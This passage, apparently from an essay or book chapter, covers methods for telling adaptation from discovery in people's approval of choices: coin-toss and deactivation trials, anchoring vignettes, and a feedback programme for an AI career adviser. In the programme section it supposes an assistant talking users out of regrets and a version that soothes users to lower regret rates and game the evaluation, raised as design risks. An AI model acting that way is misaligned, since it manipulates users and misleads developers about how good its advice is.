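Even with perfect data, the calculation can't separate adaptation from discovery. Suppose A is a flat in town and B is a cottage in the country. Perhaps 55% of people are pleasantly surprised wherever they go, because those in town discover that the neighbours are friendly and those in the country discover that they sleep better. They have all learned something true, but only about the place they chose. Alternatively, 55% of people may get used to wherever they live. Both explanations predict exactly 80% and 75%.

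Interviews before the move would help separate adaptation from discovery. Suppose that 50 of the 100 people sent to town had said they preferred the country, and 30 of these now prefer town. If 12 of the 30 had said that they wanted friendly neighbours and didn't expect to find any in town, discovery is a good explanation for their change of preference. The other 18 give reasons they hadn't mentioned before, so they may have adapted or discovered something they hadn't thought to ask about.

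An exit test would help with those 18. The researchers could have everyone swap homes, wait the same length of time and repeat the question. If people had only got used to their surroundings, they would get used to the new ones too. About 80% of those now in town would prefer town, compared with 25% of those now in the country, the same 55-point gap as before. If they had learned lasting facts about both places, the order in which they lived in them shouldn't matter, and the gap should disappear. If the figures were 68% and 46%, the gap would be 22 points, so about 40% of the original effect would still depend on where people currently live, which points to adaptation.

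The swap can mislead if some people stay attached to their first home while others favour their current one. The two biases could then cancel out, leaving no gap even though nobody had discovered anything.

### Levitt's coin

Few people would let a researcher decide where they live, but Levitt (2020), in *Heads or Tails*, found thousands who would let a coin influence a decision. He set up a website for people struggling with a choice, such as whether to quit a job, end a relationship or go on a diet. They rated their happiness, said how likely they were to make the change and then tossed a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant waiting at least that long. The study collected 22,511 usable tosses.

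Many people followed the coin. On important decisions, heads made them about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change within two months. Their earlier predictions did not reliably match what they did. Of those who had said they were certain to make the change, about 80% did so after heads and fewer than half after tails. Researchers who use a preference recorded in advance as a baseline should therefore allow that it may not be firm.

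Simply comparing people who changed with people who didn't would be misleading, since the two groups differed in age, marriage and income. Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they went on to do:

effect of changing = (average answer after heads − average answer after tails) / (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Two months after the toss, he asked people whether they had made the correct decision, scoring "correct" as 1, "wrong" as 0 and anything else as 0.5. For important decisions, making the change raised this score by 0.46 and the score for whether people would decide the same way again by 0.29. These effects apply to people who were undecided enough for a coin to sway them.

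Adaptation that works equally on both options can't explain the results, because both effects would then have been close to zero. But adaptation may be stronger among people who quit, since they usually can't go back to their old job, whereas people who stay can still leave. Gilbert and Ebert's students grew fonder of posters they couldn't exchange, and people who quit may have grown fonder of quitting in the same way.

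Approval, meaning the belief that one had decided correctly, was also only weakly correlated with happiness at two months (0.18). By then, people who had made an important change already approved of it, but the effect on their happiness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. By six months, the estimated gain in happiness was about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, whereas hedonic adaptation should have made an early gain fade. However, the researchers received only 8,159 surveys at six months, down from 13,935 at two months. They asked about the decision itself only at two months, so we don't know whether approval lasted.

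About 30% of participants named a friend or relative whom the researchers could survey. In the 2016 version of the paper, Levitt used these people to check for self-deception, since someone who has ended a relationship may not want to admit it was a mistake. When he simply compared people who made a change with people who didn't, friends' ratings of happiness gave much the same result as participants' own. Friends' ratings were too imprecise to confirm or refute anything in the comparison based on the coin. Friends rated only happiness, and Levitt later regretted not asking them about the decision.

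### Paying people to leave Facebook

The result of an exit test depends heavily on when researchers ask the question. Someone who has just left an outcome may miss it because of withdrawal, which makes the outcome look better than it was. If researchers wait for withdrawal to pass, she may have adapted to life without the outcome, which makes it look worse. Trials in which researchers pay people to leave social media show both problems.

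In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two other economists randomly assigned 2,897 Facebook users to leave for four weeks or carry on, and asked how much money they would want for staying off longer. Leaving improved people's well-being, lowered the amount they wanted, and reduced their use of Facebook after they were free to return. Their earlier attachment therefore partly failed the exit test. They may have discovered that they could do without Facebook, or they may have lost the habit and adapted to its absence. Most still wanted to be paid to stay away, so they hadn't come to prefer life without it.

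A much larger trial found a smaller benefit. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, paid people to leave one of the two platforms for the six weeks before the 2020 US election. A control group left for only the first week. The longer absence improved a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. On average, this is like four people in every hundred saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

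Withdrawal probably didn't affect these figures much, because the final survey asked about the previous four weeks and so missed any distress in the first fortnight. But people didn't leave social media altogether. In Allcott and colleagues' phone data, about three-quarters of the time saved on Facebook and all of the time saved on Instagram went to other apps, so the trial mostly compared Facebook or Instagram with their competitors.

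Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and everyone who took part had agreed to leave for $25 a week. The most devoted users, whose attachment is the most important to test, would have refused. In trials with smaller demands, people may agree to take part but not comply. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) reports four experiments with more than 870 participants in total. Researchers told some of them to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health didn't improve, but the vast majority exceeded their limits, so the experiments provide little evidence about what would have happened if they had cut back.

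Quitting a platform alone is also different from everyone quitting it. UNSW (2026) describes a study in which students wanted $59 to give up TikTok while others kept using it, but would have paid $28 to have it shut down for everyone. A student who turns down an offer to leave shows that she would rather use TikTok than be the only one without it, but she may still wish it didn't exist.

People may also put the same value on two outcomes because they have adapted to each. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in which Facebook randomly removed adverts from some users' feeds for years. In a sample of 53,083, users with and without adverts did not differ significantly in how much they would need to be paid to leave Facebook. One possible explanation is that adverts do users little harm. Another is that users with adverts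 have stopped noticing them, while users without adverts have stopped appreciating their absence. To help separate these explanations, researchers could switch adverts on or off for some people in each group, then repeat the measurement soon afterwards and much later.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most participants used AI mainly for tasks rather than company. Those who gave it up for longer became slightly less lonely, spent more time socialising and met more people in person. Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

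Two weeks after the participants who gave up AI had gone back to using it, they were still less lonely than the control group. If they had only adapted to its absence, one might expect the benefit to fade once they returned. They may have learned that asking a colleague for help is pleasant, or they may have made friends who were still around two weeks later. Only the first is a discovery about AI that should change how they judge their old habits, and we can't tell from the loneliness scores which of the two happened.

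### Checking whether the scale has moved

Exit tests and random assignment both rely on people's answers, which can change because of scale recalibration. One check is an anchoring vignette, a short description of an imaginary person whose situation people rate on the same scale as their own. Ruth might read about Maria, who works in a call centre, earns an average wage, gets home by six and finds most of her calls dull. Suppose Ruth rates her own job at 6 in the second month and 8 in the twelfth, and rates Maria's at 4 and then 5. Maria's job hasn't changed, so Ruth has probably become a more generous rater, which may explain about one of the two points by which her rating of her own job rose.

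Another check is to ask her in the twelfth month to re-rate the second month by her present standards. If she gives it a 7, her rating has risen by only one point on a consistent scale. Health researchers call this a then-test.

Both the vignettes and the then-test can mislead. Ruth may rate Maria's job higher because she now cares more about getting home by six, which would be a change in her preferences rather than in how she uses the scale. Researchers can use several vignettes that differ in pay, hours and interest to see whether all the ratings rise or only those for jobs with free evenings. She may also judge strangers by a different standard from the one she uses for herself. The then-test depends on memory. The hip and knee patients remembered their earlier state accurately, but the breast cancer survivors remembered theirs as much worse than it was. If Ruth believes she has settled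 in well, she may likewise remember a worse beginning than she had, and the test would then exaggerate her improvement. Keeping her original answers and a few diary entries from the second month would help reveal this.

Even a perfect correction for recalibration leaves hedonic adaptation and changed preferences in place.

### Measuring the outcome without asking for approval

Researchers can also measure things that don't depend on whether Ruth approves, such as her pay, her working hours, how well she sleeps and how often she sees her friends. They need the same measures for people who took the school job, because a good salary at the insurer doesn't show that she would have been worse off teaching. Foster's team could make this comparison with credit records because it had them for both groups of women.

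Such measures can reveal when people would have approved whatever happened. If people who followed an assistant's advice approve as often as everyone else but have lost more sleep and more friends, adaptation becomes a serious possibility. The measures can't show that Ruth is wrong to think the job was worth it, since she may care more about something nobody measured. They are also less independent of Ruth's own account if they come from people who have heard it. A sister who reports that Ruth is thriving may be repeating what Ruth has told her.

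The choice of measures should come before the results. Otherwise, a developer could look through pay, sleep and friendships and report whichever improved.

### A feedback programme for an AI adviser

A developer could combine these designs to find out whether its assistant gives good career advice. It would need users' consent to contact them for at least a year or two. It would also need people, rather than the assistant, to do the interviews, because an assistant that asked Ruth whether she had any regrets might also talk her out of them.

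| When | What to record | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | Her options, which she prefers, what matters to her, what she expects, and a few questions asked twice | Discovery, and ordinary noise in her answers |
| During the advice | What the assistant recommended, in what order, and what it left out | Steering |
| After three months | Which expectations proved wrong, and what she dislikes | Discovery, before she has fully settled in |
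| After one and two years | The same preference question, her reasons, vignettes, pay, hours and health | Adaptation and recalibration |
| If she leaves | The same questions soon after leaving and again six months later | Withdrawal, then adaptation to the new job |

BITE's follow-ups after about two days would catch factual mistakes in the advice, but nobody adapts to a job in two days. Asking only after two years would miss the early complaints that people later forget.

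The developer can't assign jobs at random, but for users who are torn between two reasonable options, it could randomly choose which one the assistant describes first, and then use Levitt's calculation. If the order changes some people's choices and affects them in no other way, later differences between the groups show how the choice affected those people. If the order changed choices by 11 percentage points, as the coin did, the calculation would divide every difference by 0.11, multiplying any error by about nine. Matching the precision of a trial in which everyone complied would take roughly 80 times as many people.

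To decide how much approval and regret are worth, the developer could audit a sample of users in detail, using their earlier statements and the independent measures to judge how well the advice had served them. Suppose the auditors find 200 people who were well served and 200 who were badly served:

| | Approve after a year | Regret after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Well served | 170 | 30 |
| Badly served | 110 | 90 |

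The likelihood ratio for approval is 0.85/0.55, or about 1.5, so starting from even odds, one user's approval raises the probability that she was well served to 61%. The ratio for regret is 0.45/0.15, or 3, so from the same starting odds, one user's regret raises the probability that she was badly served to 75%. Regret is therefore worth investigating case by case, and individual approvals shouldn't count as successes. Because of adaptation, regret will often be the stronger signal, but the developer should check this in its own data, because some people regret whatever they choose.

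The same audit can correct the overall figures. If 24% of a later group of users regret following the advice, the share who were badly served is

(24% − 15%) / (45% − 15%) = 30%

The correction holds only while neither regret rate changes. If a new version of the assistant were better at soothing people, it would lower the regret rate among the badly served, and its advice would look better under the formula even if it had not improved. The developer would have to repeat the audit for each version, and should also avoid training the assistant directly on low regret, which would reward soothing.

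Hindsight simulation could still help with missing facts, such as a long commute or a misquoted salary.

### Decisions that nobody should randomise or reverse

Levitt's participants tossed coins over serious decisions, including 1,686 tosses about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child. They had come to the site because they couldn't decide, they knew it was an experiment, and no one would mistake a coin toss for informed advice about their marriage. Users may well believe that an AI assistant's advice is informed, so if it recommended a divorce at random, they could take the recommendation for a considered judgment. A developer running such a study would at least have to tell users that chance had played a part, and should vary only the advice it would be willing to give anyway.

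Some advice should never vary at random, even with consent. If women ask whether to leave husbands who beat them, no experiment could justify telling half of them to stay. The same applies to advice for someone thinking about suicide, or for a patient choosing between a treatment that works and one that doesn't. Random assignment is defensible only where informed people could reasonably disagree about which option is better and a mistake wouldn't be catastrophic.

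Exit tests can be used in fewer cases. Nobody can undo the birth of a child or the amputation of a leg, and a developer should not encourage a contented couple to separate for six months to see whether their approval lasts. Even where leaving is possible, someone may lose her pension or her home by doing so, and an offer to leave tests her approval only if she could afford to accept it.

For decisions like these, researchers have to find comparisons they didn't set up themselves. Foster compared women on either side of a clinic's time limit, and Smith and colleagues compared people with permanent and reversible colostomies. An AI developer could look for similar accidents, such as an outage that left some users to decide alone during the week they had planned to ask for advice. The developer could compare their answers with those of users who had asked the week before, as long as both groups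 had recorded beforehand what they wanted.
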